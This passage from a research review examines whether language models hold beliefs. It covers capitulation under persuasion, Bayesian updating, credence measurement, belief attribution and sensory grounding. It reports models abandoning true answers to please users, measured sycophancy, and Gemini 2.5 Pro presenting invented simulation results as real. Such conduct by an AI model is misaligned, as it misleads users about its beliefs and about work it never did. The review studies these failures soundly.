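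Politeness best explains why some models gave in to appeals to friendship, since the script asked for a plain statement with no caveats. Like the hotel clerk with the angry guest, such a model could agree outwardly and keep its belief, though its answers would be unreliable for anyone who insisted. Politeness explains less about the February models, many of which kept their answers when the user was displeased and changed them only in response to arguments.

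Pretence is harder to rule out. Sokol's team excluded replies that were explicitly hypothetical, but a model can play along without saying so. The harm test that Slocum's team used would help. Someone could ask a model that has just accepted 2 + 2 = 5 whether two 2 mg doses of a drug would exceed a patient's limit of 4 mg. If the model answers no, it was probably never relying on the new sum.

Existing results conflict on whether a probe can show that a model's belief has changed when it gives way under pressure. When Sturgeon and colleagues told a model to speak as Darwin, its probe scores barely changed. In Slocum's experiment, however, persuasive instructions alone made a probe classify most false claims as true, even though the models often dropped those claims under scrutiny. The two studies used different instructions and different kinds of question. The probe in Slocum's experiment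 may also have partly detected how well a claim fitted the text before it. If so, after twenty turns of talk about a flat Earth, it would also classify the claim that the Earth is flat as true, whether or not the model believed it.

The remaining possibility is that the models never had a belief about the claim. This is plausible for obscure facts that a model abandons as soon as another agent disagrees. It is less plausible for the shape of the Earth, which every model defended with reasons at first and some defended through many kinds of pressure. A system with no belief on the subject should be about as easy to argue into the truth as out of it, but Sokol's team only tried to argue models out of it. Running the same script on a model that starts from a false claim, such as an implanted one, would show whether a claim's truth affects how long the model defends it.

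## Whether models weigh evidence and change their minds as people do

If the traveller had given the chatbot real evidence that Australia's capital was moving to Sydney, the chatbot should have started to doubt its answer. How much it doubted should have depended on the strength of the evidence, since a rumour deserves less weight than an official announcement.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the right amount. If H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence, then

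P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the credence in H before the evidence, P(H | E) is the credence after it, and P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true.

Suppose a model has to choose between answers a and b and is 80% sure of b. An adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. The adviser had a 30% chance of saying this if b is correct and a 70% chance if a is correct. The model's confidence in b should therefore fall to

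(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

Counting gives the same result. In 100 questions like this one, the model answers 80 correctly, and the adviser wrongly contradicts 24 of those answers. The adviser also rightly contradicts 14 of the model's 20 wrong answers. The model is therefore right in 24 of their 38 disagreements, so it should keep its answer but be less confident in it. If the adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to 90%.

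This assumes the model and the adviser make their mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the model should defer less. For example, if both are right on 65 of the 100 questions, the model alone is right on 15 and the adviser alone on 5, so after a disagreement the model should still be 75% sure of its own answer.

### Advice from another model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, built an experiment around this calculation. They asked a model which of two numbers was the latitude of a city, then told it that another language model, which they had invented, had answered the same question. This adviser's answer agreed with the model's, disagreed with it or was blank, and the adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The model then gave its final answer.

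In half of the conditions, the researchers also replaced the model's first answer with "xx". This amounts to erasing the model's memory of its answer, which researchers cannot do to a human participant. They still had a measure of the model's confidence in that answer, because they had calculated it from the probabilities the model assigned to "a" and "b".

Gemma 3 12B, the small Google model used in the main tests, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the first answer gave the model no new evidence, since that answer had come from knowledge it still had. The table shows how many percentage points Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below what Bayes' rule required.

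| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agreed | +5 | +9 |
| Disagreed | −30 | +9 |

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, an adviser's disagreement moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreement moved it only about 1.1 times as far. At that rate, if an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed with a model that was 80% sure of its answer, the model's confidence would fall to about 37% instead of 63%, and it would switch to the other answer. Gemma usually followed an adviser with that accuracy unless it was more than 96% sure of its own answer, whereas by Bayes' rule it should have switched only if it was less than 70% sure. When it was less than 77% sure, it usually followed even an adviser that the prompt described as no better than chance.

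The right-hand column is more relevant to chatbots, because a model in an ordinary conversation can see its earlier replies. In that condition, Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice the weight it deserved, but seeing its own answer raised its confidence by more than enough to offset this, so it ended slightly too confident.

Gemma kept its earlier answer more often when it could see it, but it wasn't simply copying. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one on an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, Gemma corrected it 74.5% of the time. When they said that the answer came from a different model, Gemma changed it about equally often whether or not it could see it. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also tended to keep a visible answer, though developers have released much stronger models since.

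### Comparison with human biases

People also favour what they have already chosen. In one experiment that Kumaran's team cite, people judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction, and their estimates leaned towards their first judgement. People are also known to show confirmation bias, seeking out and favouring information that supports their view. Gemma instead gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with its answer. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential. They tested no people on the latitude questions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have resisted a worthless adviser better.

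People don't follow Bayes' rule consistently either. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) lists several known departures, including conservatism, in which people revise their beliefs less than the evidence warrants, and base-rate neglect, which can make them revise too much. As an example of base-rate neglect, suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test always detects it but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the disease, but many people say 95%.

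Atwell's team also try to separate good updating from sycophancy. A user's opinion may be evidence, so shifting towards it isn't necessarily sycophantic. They therefore measure how much further a model shifts towards an opinion when the user holds it than when an unnamed third party does, and count the difference as sycophancy. They found this extra shift in forecasts of how conversations would end and in moral and cultural judgements. It made updating worse in models that already shifted too far, but could accidentally improve it in models that shifted too little. Some of the extra shift could be reasonable, though, since a user who asks how a negotiation will end may know the people involved.

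Vitali and Banaji (2026) compared models with people more directly in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both fairly old models by then, a task that Cao and colleagues had given to people in 2019. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants estimate how likely each is to be the doctor, learn that one of them recently performed surgery, and estimate again. They also say what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery, which lets the researchers calculate what the second estimate should have been.

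The 294 people and the models all came close to Bayes' rule. But the models nearly always answered that no nurse performs surgery. If that is true, whoever operated must be the doctor, and the second estimate should be 100% whatever the first one was. Claude answered 100% every time when it gave the surgery figures first, but its median answer was 95% when it gave them last. It apparently didn't apply its estimate for nurses until it had written it down. The order of the questions also affected people, but less.

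In other experiments, people and models rated a hypothetical person who reasoned the same way and concluded that the man was more likely to be the surgeon. Cao's participants judged such a person unintelligent and immoral, and the models did so even more strongly. The models' beliefs were not necessarily inconsistent, because someone can think a statement is probably true and still disapprove of saying it. But it is harder to justify the models judging a person unintelligent for reaching the same conclusion they did.

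### How researchers measure a credence

All these comparisons need a number for how sure the model is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three ways to get one, using the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*:

- **Reported confidence:** ask the model how sure it is. If it answers "75%", take its credence to be 0.75.
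- **Consistency:** ask who directed the film 100 times. If it names Fincher 95 times, take its credence to be about 0.95.
- **Output probability:** ask whether Fincher directed the film, and look up the probability of the token "Yes" before the software picks one.

They doubt all three. Software picks the reported confidence figure at random from several the model might have given, so a single report is unreliable. A model could also report sensible figures just by imitating someone who judges their own confidence well.

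Repeating the question reduces the element of chance, but the spread of answers depends on settings that the user chooses. One of these is the temperature, T. The network gives each token a score x, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(x/T) / (sum of e^(x/T) over all tokens).

If the only two candidate answers are "Fincher" with a score of 2 and "Tarantino" with a score of 0, the probability of "Fincher" is 88% at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model, so it presumably doesn't change the model's credence either. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is typically 1, but they still see no established reason why the spread of answers should match a credence.

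Output probabilities belong to tokens, whereas credences belong to propositions, and a model can agree in many words. Suppose it gives "Yes" 50%, other words for yes 15%, words for no 15%, "probably" 12%, and irrelevant tokens the remaining 8%. Its credence could be 0.50 if only "Yes" counts, or 0.65 if all the words for yes count. Another proposal leaves out everything except words for yes and no:

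credence = P(yes words) / (P(yes words) + P(no words)) = 0.65 / 0.80 ≈ 0.81.

But "probably" also expresses an attitude toward the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a model's 12% chance of writing "probably" with its 50% chance of writing "Yes". These probabilities also change if the question begins with "Is it true that".

Kumaran's experiment avoids some of this, because the model could only finish a set phrase with "a" or "b", but temperature is still a problem. The team calculated confidence at a temperature of 3.3, which best matched Gemma's confidence to how often it was right. An answer with 80% confidence at that temperature would have 99% at a temperature of 1. Perhaps Gemma was really 99% sure and the correction hid its overconfidence. The size of the errors in the table therefore depends on the temperature the researchers chose. But changing the temperature can't move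 the more likely of two answers below 50%, so at any temperature Gemma was wrong to follow an adviser that did no better than chance.

Human credences are hard to measure too. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica's satirical dialogue about objections to the word "beliefs", the speaker points out that people's reports depend on how researchers ask, and that their probabilities often break the rules of probability. Keeling and Street agree that a single report is also an unreliable guide to a person's credence. Their objections are strongest against treating any single output as the model's credence. Researchers can instead treat each output as an imperfect measurement and check whether many of them indicate the same underlying number.

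### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder took this approach, in keeping with interpretationism. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

Models answered 16 prompts about each case, estimating how likely the event was in three and making a decision in the other 13. Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, a model might have to act if the probability was above 33%, decide whether to act when missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to take a bet that would win two points or lose one. Anyone who wants the best average result should use the same credence threshold in all three.

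They then looked for a single number z, between 0 and 1, that would explain a model's answers to all 16 prompts about a case. In one version of their analysis, the odds that the model acts are

odds of acting = A × (odds of z / odds of the threshold)^β,

where A is the model's general readiness to act and β is how closely it follows its belief. Take A = 1, a credence of 50% and a threshold of 33%. If β is 1, the model acts 67% of the time, and if β is 10, it acts 99.9% of the time.

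Smolin and Wilder used z to predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. For the strongest models, predictions remained accurate even for a framing of the decision, or a whole domain, that they had left out when fitting the formula.

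The results also address some of Keeling and Street's doubts. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. It is therefore a good measure of whatever guides those models' decisions, but a poor one in weak models. Weak models also often needed a higher credence to place a bet than to act on a stated threshold, even when the two choices were equivalent. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested.

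z might only summarise the case, since any system that used a patient's age and blood pressure would give related answers to all the questions about that patient. To separate the belief from the case, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. Answers given after the same piece of reasoning also predicted each other better than answers given after different pieces, sometimes much better. So a model's belief about a case can depend on which reasoning it happens to write.

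This affects which entity we should say holds the belief, because two conversations with the same weights and the same facts can reach different views, much as two doctors with the same training may disagree about a patient. This also departs from the simplest reading of Bayes' rule, in which only new evidence changes a credence. People also change their minds by thinking things over, because nobody immediately sees everything that follows from what they know. Smolin and Wilder didn't ask people their questions, so we can't say whether one number would predict human answers as well.

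### Larger models and longer games

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether base models follow Bayes' rule more closely as they get larger. In one of their examples, a text says "I prefer reading social observers" and then "My favourite author is". They measured how far the first sentence moved the model's probabilities from William Shakespeare towards Jane Austen. By Bayes' rule, the change in the odds should depend on how much more likely the model finds that sentence in a text by an Austen reader:

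expected change = ln [P(sentence | Austen) / P(sentence | Shakespeare)]

observed change = ln (odds of Austen after) − ln (odds of Austen before).

If the sentence is four times as likely from an Austen reader, the odds of Austen should quadruple. The team scored each model by the correlation between the expected and observed changes over thousands of such cases. The score rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 in Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion weights, and was closely related to model size across five families.

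The changes were too small, which a high correlation does not rule out. For the largest Qwen model, the slope of the observed changes against the expected ones was 0.48, while Bayes' rule requires 1. The probabilities are also for the next name in a text, so they are weaker evidence about what the model takes to be true.

Models can also get worse at updating their beliefs within a single interaction. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play repeated games against an opponent of unknown type. Suppose one type plays action A 80% of the time and the other plays it 40% of the time. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the first type should double, whether it is round 2 or round 10.

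Probes that read the opponent's type from the models' activations showed changes of about the right size in early rounds and smaller changes later. Agreement with Bayes' rule fell below half of its starting value by round 10, and by the third turn in two more complicated games. The opponent's first and latest moves were also easier to read from the activations than those in between. People similarly remember the beginning and end of a list best, but these games had no human players for comparison.

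The probes were usually more accurate than what the models said when asked. In nearly 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to the opponent's strategy as decoded by the probe. Shifting the activations towards a different strategy changed the models' choices only weakly. These states were therefore only partly belief-like by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, because they held good information that the models mostly failed to act on. But the main prompt told the models to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning first.

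In these two studies, models updated too little, whereas Gemma updated too much when an adviser disagreed. Imran's models had no post-training, so the difference might come from training that rewards deference. But Sobotka's models had post-training and still updated too little. The evidence in their games came from an opponent's moves rather than anyone's opinion, so a model may react strongly to being contradicted but weakly to evidence it has to interpret.

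### With and without written reasoning

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how much written reasoning helps. They invented eight classes of protein and six laboratory tests, and told the model how likely each test result was for each class. The model then chose tests, saw the results and gave a probability for each class. Because the classes and tests were invented, the model couldn't rely on what it had read about real proteins.

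When models had to answer immediately, they deviated greatly from Bayes' rule. By the end of the experiments, they gave the true class on average over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal observer did. With written reasoning, recent models came close to the ideal observer, and Gemma-4-31B matched it. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

A harder version could not be solved exactly with a formula, so it required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this need without a hint. It had no way to run a simulation, but it reported invented results as if it had run one. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation and matched the ideal observer.

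These tests show that models can apply Bayes' rule when the problem supplies all the probabilities, but not that they weigh evidence this way outside probability problems. A student can solve the disease problem in a statistics exam and still panic after testing positive. Kumaran's question about latitudes is closer to everyday use, although it also gave the adviser's accuracy as a number.

Filbry's team also tested whether models' probabilities were consistent by trying to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone is 60% sure that one team will win a match and 50% sure that the other will, and there can be no draw. They would pay 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if the first team wins, and 50p for a ticket that returns £1 if the second team wins, so they would spend £1.10 and get back £1. When the researchers asked models related questions about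 future events in separate conversations, they could usually construct such bets from the answers. When they asked the same questions in one conversation, they could do so in only 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that models know the rules of probability but have no shared record to keep separate conversations consistent. This seems right, but consistency within a conversation is also easy, because a model that has just written 60% only has to subtract it from 100% to get the other figure. People who answered such questions months apart might be no more consistent than the models were across separate conversations, but the study didn't make this comparison.

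A model's own answers can also stabilize its probabilities. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. If its probabilities were coherent, their average shouldn't drift, because its own answers add no new information. But the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. The researchers think the earlier answers give the model a summary of how uncertain it is. In Kumaran's experiment, by contrast, seeing a single earlier answer made Gemma overconfident.

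### Telling belief from knowledge

To weigh what other people say, a model also has to distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Belief in the Machine* with 13 kinds of question. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" The answer is yes, because the question is about the user's belief. Older models answered correctly 54.4% of the time when a false belief was stated in the first person and 80.7% when it was stated in the third person.

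The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. GPT-4o correctly acknowledged 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones, and DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's 2025 summary, the models tended to correct the user's mistake instead of acknowledging the belief. When the belief belonged to someone else, such as "Mary", newer models were only 1.6% less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones.

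If these models lacked the idea of a false belief, they should have failed with Mary too. They more likely treated "I believe" as a request to check the claim, which is often what a user wants. The mistake can still do harm. A patient with a delusion, or a psychiatrist who describes one in the first person to test a chatbot, needs the chatbot to register the belief before disputing it.

Newer models do very well on some tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. In one from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a character wrongly thinks that an object is in a blue container. GPT-5 gave a probability of nearly 100% that the character would look in the blue container, even when given the information that the object was in a red one. Human adults' estimate that the character would look in the red container rose by 11 percentage points when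 they knew the object was there. GPT-5 didn't show this bias, which is called the "curse of knowledge".

This is a standard kind of psychology experiment, however, and models do worse when they have to work out for themselves who knows what. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026), models had to predict a character's actions from what that character knew. Most did little better than guessing. GPT-5 scored 0.57 at its low reasoning setting, while people scored 0.92. Longer reasoning didn't clearly help.

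*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compared people with 41 open-weight models and also found that people were more sensitive to what characters knew. But a story's wording affected people and models to a similar extent. Both were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when a story used the phrase "John thinks" than when it only described where he looked.

The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* gives results for more recent models. On its strictest score, a model gets credit only if it correctly answers several differently worded questions that need the same reasoning. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023, and GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people. People did almost equally well on every kind of question. Models could often say what one character believed but had more trouble listing everyone who had the relevant information.

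## Whether models know what the senses tell people

A person blind from birth can learn from other people that lemons are yellow and that yellow is more like orange than like blue, but she can't look at a bowl of fruit and pick out the yellow ones. A language model that has received only text is in her position for every sense. Text might still teach it much of what people know about colours, tastes and weights. Training on images might supply some of what text leaves out, and handling objects with a robot arm might supply more.

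### How much text says about the senses

Psychologists measure the sensory side of a word's meaning by asking people to rate, for example, how strongly they experience a flower by smelling. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) put such questions about 4,442 words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Newer models have since replaced all four. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants, and the models got matching instructions.

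Seven of the questions, such as how exciting or pleasant a word is, mentioned no sense or movement. Six were about the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five were about actions with body parts such as the hands or feet. For each question and model, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

| Kind of question | Comparisons | No sign that the model agreed less than a person would |
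|---|---|---|
| No sense or movement named | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Actions | 20 | 2 |

All six of the good results on senses and actions were GPT-4's.

The researchers also compared how the ratings arrange words in relation to each other. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is closer to noodles once taste and appearance count too. If aₖ and bₖ are the ratings of two words on question k, the distance between the words is

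d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …].

The models' distances best matched people's on questions that named no sense or movement. The two OpenAI models matched people worst on actions, while Google's did about equally poorly on senses and actions. Xu's team suggest that the match is poor for actions because people seldom describe movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

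A model's low agreement with people is less of a failure where people disagree among themselves. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, measured how much people agree with each other on 3,611 words by repeatedly splitting the raters into two groups of ten. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

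| Sense | Between two groups of people | GPT-4 and people | GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Touch | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Inside the body | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Sight | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Smell | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Taste | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

On taste and smell, both models agreed with people about as well as one group of people agreed with another. A correlation can hide differences in level, though. For "teatime", GPT-4o rated taste at 4.4 out of 5 and touch at 2.9, while people gave 2.67 and 1.29. The study's overall measure has the same blind spot. If m and h are the model's and people's six ratings of a word, the measure is

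1 − (m·h)/(|m||h|),

which is only 0.032 for "teatime" and would stay the same if the model doubled all its ratings. Lee's team found that the models generally gave higher ratings than people and spread them over more senses.

### Colours, notes and tastes

An earlier study, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), got much better results by instead asking GPT models how similar two colours, notes or flavours were, based on written descriptions. The best model's answers correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both colour and loudness, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the sound of different instruments. The correlation between two halves of the human group was only 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 did as well as people on those two.

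When the researchers turned the similarities into maps, the colours formed the familiar colour wheel and the notes formed a spiral. One turn of the spiral is an octave, a doubling of frequency. Western listeners hear notes an octave apart as especially alike, and the models rated them that way too.

The descriptions contained some of the answer. A colour's code gives its amounts of red, green and blue, so #FF0000 is pure red and #A020F0 is a purple made of 160 parts red, 32 green and 240 blue. A model could use these numbers to judge how similar two colours are. It also doesn't have to hear an octave to know that the two notes sound alike, because any introduction to music theory explains it. GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios when the researchers asked for its reasons. The result is strong evidence that text contains knowledge about perception, but it isn't evidence that the models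 perceive anything.

This also helps reconcile the study with Xu's. People have measured colour and pitch precisely and written a great deal about both. Flavours and the sounds of instruments have no equally exact notation, and the models did worse on them.

The models and 154 people also named 330 colours in English or Russian, choosing from 15 names for each. Russian has separate everyday words for darker and lighter blue, and GPT-4 divided the blues roughly as Russian speakers did. But in English it called 46 of the colours turquoise, while people called 15 of them turquoise.

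### Knowing it and thinking of it

Newer models' ratings of words match people's quite well. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) had 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 751 nouns on 14 features, such as colour, taste, movement and emotion. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.87 between people's own ratings. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's.

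The same models answered very differently from people when asked to list any four properties, situations or associations for an abstract word such as "art". A person might write "a colourful painting" or "awe". Another language model sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and verbal associations. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer answers about feelings.

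The researchers then checked whether models and people gave each kind of answer for the same words. Suppose people mention feelings in 60% of their answers for "grief", 40% for "freedom" and 10% for "theory". A model with 30%, 20% and 5% would have a correlation of 1 with people, even though it mentions feelings half as often. The best model tested reached only 0.38, averaged over the four kinds of answer, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. Larger models did no better. The models agreed with one another much more than with people.

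The people in this experiment responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations. This difference can't fully explain such a large gap, and a second experiment with a different word list gave almost the same result, 0.37 against 0.92. But the task measures what comes to mind, which isn't the same as what someone knows. A person asked about art may remember a concert she went to last year, while a model has no such experience to draw on and has been post-trained to answer as an assistant would. Chlapanis and colleagues found that base models were somewhat closer to people.

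Other evidence suggests that models contain more sensory knowledge than their answers show. In two Gemma models, Chlapanis's team found internal features that tracked the human ratings, sometimes more closely than the model's own ratings did. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings. The match between its arrangement of English words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although the model had received no new pictures, sounds or smells.

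Two results make it more likely that the training brought out information the model already had, rather than teaching it only how people use a rating scale. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58, and although those ratings covered only the senses, they also improved the model's ratings of bodily actions. But training in a question-and-answer format barely helped with ratings, so the model had partly learned a particular task. Either way, a low score from a model without this training is poor evidence that the information was missing from the text it learned from.

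### What people blind from birth know about colour

Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University tested John Locke's view that someone born blind could never truly understand colour. The National Eye Institute (2021) reports that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, adds that people born blind make much the same inferences as sighted people about the colours of completely new objects.

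Language is the obvious source of this knowledge, and van Paridon and Lupyan examined how language could convey it in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*. They used data from 12 people blind from birth and 150 sighted people, who had rated nine colours on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. The two groups gave very similar answers, though blind people agreed with one another less.

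The researchers then trained a simple program on fiction. It gives each word a list of numbers, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. To place blue between cold and hot, they calculated

cos(hot − cold, blue),

which is positive if blue leans towards hot and negative if it leans towards cold. If hot − cold were (2, 0) and blue were (−1, 1), the result would be about −0.71, so blue would count as cold. These scores predicted the ratings of both groups, only slightly better for sighted people.

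The predictions were just as good after the researchers deleted every sentence, such as "his lips were blue with cold", that contained both a colour and one of the words from the scales. They got much worse when the researchers deleted sentences with a linking word, such as "ice" for blue and cold. The amount of text removed wasn't the reason, because this deletion removed 31% of the text, and deleting 80% by a different rule did less damage. A reader can learn that green goes with unripe because both words turn up with tomatoes, even without reading a sentence that links them directly.

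Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, used the same kind of ratings as Xu's team. They asked 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted people, how strongly people experience 100 things through each sense. The average rating for sight was 4.09 among blind participants and 4.36 among sighted ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Blind participants rated touch higher than sighted participants did, at 3.35 compared with 2.74.

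The instructions asked about people in general because the researchers expected blind participants to answer zero for sight if asked about themselves. The study therefore measures what blind people know about seeing. This makes it a fair comparison for language models, because a text-only model's ratings could at most measure the same kind of knowledge.

Blind people's knowledge has gaps too. Speed and colleagues describe an experiment in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are bigger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be bigger than cows. In another, blind people didn't use colour to sort fruit and vegetables, although most could name the colours. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less so than sighted people.

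The comparison between blind people and text-only models has an important limit, because blind people have other senses. Someone who can't see has still held a hot cup, bitten into an unripe plum and dropped things. When she reads that red is hot, she knows what heat is. Blindness shows that people can do without one sense if they have language and other senses, but a text-only model has no senses at all, and no comparable group of people exists.

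### What images add

Xu's team tested the effect of images by comparing GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from pictures, with the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM. They first measured how strongly each feature correlated with sight in people's ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a word is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. If images help, they should help most with the features that correlate strongly with sight. The models trained on images did improve more on those features. The correlation with sight explained 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, but only 26% for Gemini over PaLM.

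GPT-4 was also a stronger model in other ways, and Xu and colleagues say that isolating the effect of images is challenging. Two other comparisons suggest that images don't explain the improvement. In Marjieh's study, GPT-4 improved on the average of the older models by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, which pictures shouldn't help with. Marjieh and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to richer text. In Lee's study, GPT-4o, which also takes in sound and video, matched people less closely on sight than GPT-4 did. To settle this, someone would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included pictures.

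A rating task may also be the wrong way to test for grounded understanding. A model could be excellent at finding a lemon in a photograph and still give odd ratings of how much people experience a lemon by touch.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, didn't ask about the senses at all. They collected 4.7 million judgements from language models, with and without image input, about sets of three objects drawn from 1,854. With that many objects there are about a billion possible sets of three, so the researchers needed a way to generalise from a small share of them. Methods of this kind give each object a list of numbers, x, and choose the numbers so that the probability of treating objects i and j as the most alike of three is

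P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

With only two numbers per object, a cat and a dog might both be (2, 0) and a hammer (0, 2). The cat and dog would then come out as the closest pair about 96% of the time.

Du's team needed 66 numbers to describe each object. People could interpret the numbers, and the objects formed groups much like those in human minds. The numbers also matched patterns of activity in areas of the human brain that respond to bodies, places and faces. This is good evidence that models organise objects much as people do, though Du and colleagues say that the two ways of organising them aren't identical. It doesn't show that a model sees a cat as people do, since knowing that cats are more like dogs than like hammers doesn't require sight.

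### How a word comes to depend on a scene

A more direct test is whether a model's choice of word depends on what it is shown. This is a version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies how small networks learn to make this connection.

The researchers started with transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. Before training, the "book" in the note "child takes book from mother" was therefore no more related to the spoken "book" than to "spoon". The network had to learn any connection during training, which consisted only of predicting the next token.

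In the test, a note said that a child had asked for a new book, and the network had to complete the spoken words "I love this". The researchers measured its surprisal at the spoken "book", which is calculated in the same way as the training loss. They then replaced the book in the note with something else, such as a toy, and calculated

gain = (surprisal with the wrong object) − (surprisal with the right object).

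If the network gave "book" a probability of 2% after the right note and 0.5% after the wrong one, the gain would be ln 4, or about 1.4. They averaged this gain over 100 nouns, each with 99 wrong objects and ten contexts.

The gain grew steadily during training. At first it was largest for words whose two tokens often appeared near each other in the transcripts, but this link weakened as the gain kept growing. The networks had evidently learned something more general than which tokens appear together. The LSTM, an older kind of network that compresses all earlier input into a single running summary, showed almost no gain.

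The researchers then looked for the parts responsible in a 12-layer network. They found attention heads, mostly around the seventh and eighth layers, that carried information from the object in the note to the point where the network was about to produce the word. Switching these heads off raised the surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, roughly halving the probability of the right word. Switching off the same number of other heads made no difference.

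The "scene" in this experiment was made of words, and the researchers accept that this version is about how a network ties symbols to one another. They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. A separate network, trained only on images, turned each photograph into a set of patches. An image generator painted over the object to create the wrong scene. The gain was smaller but again grew during training, and switching off the heads that linked the object's patches to the word did more harm than switching off other heads.

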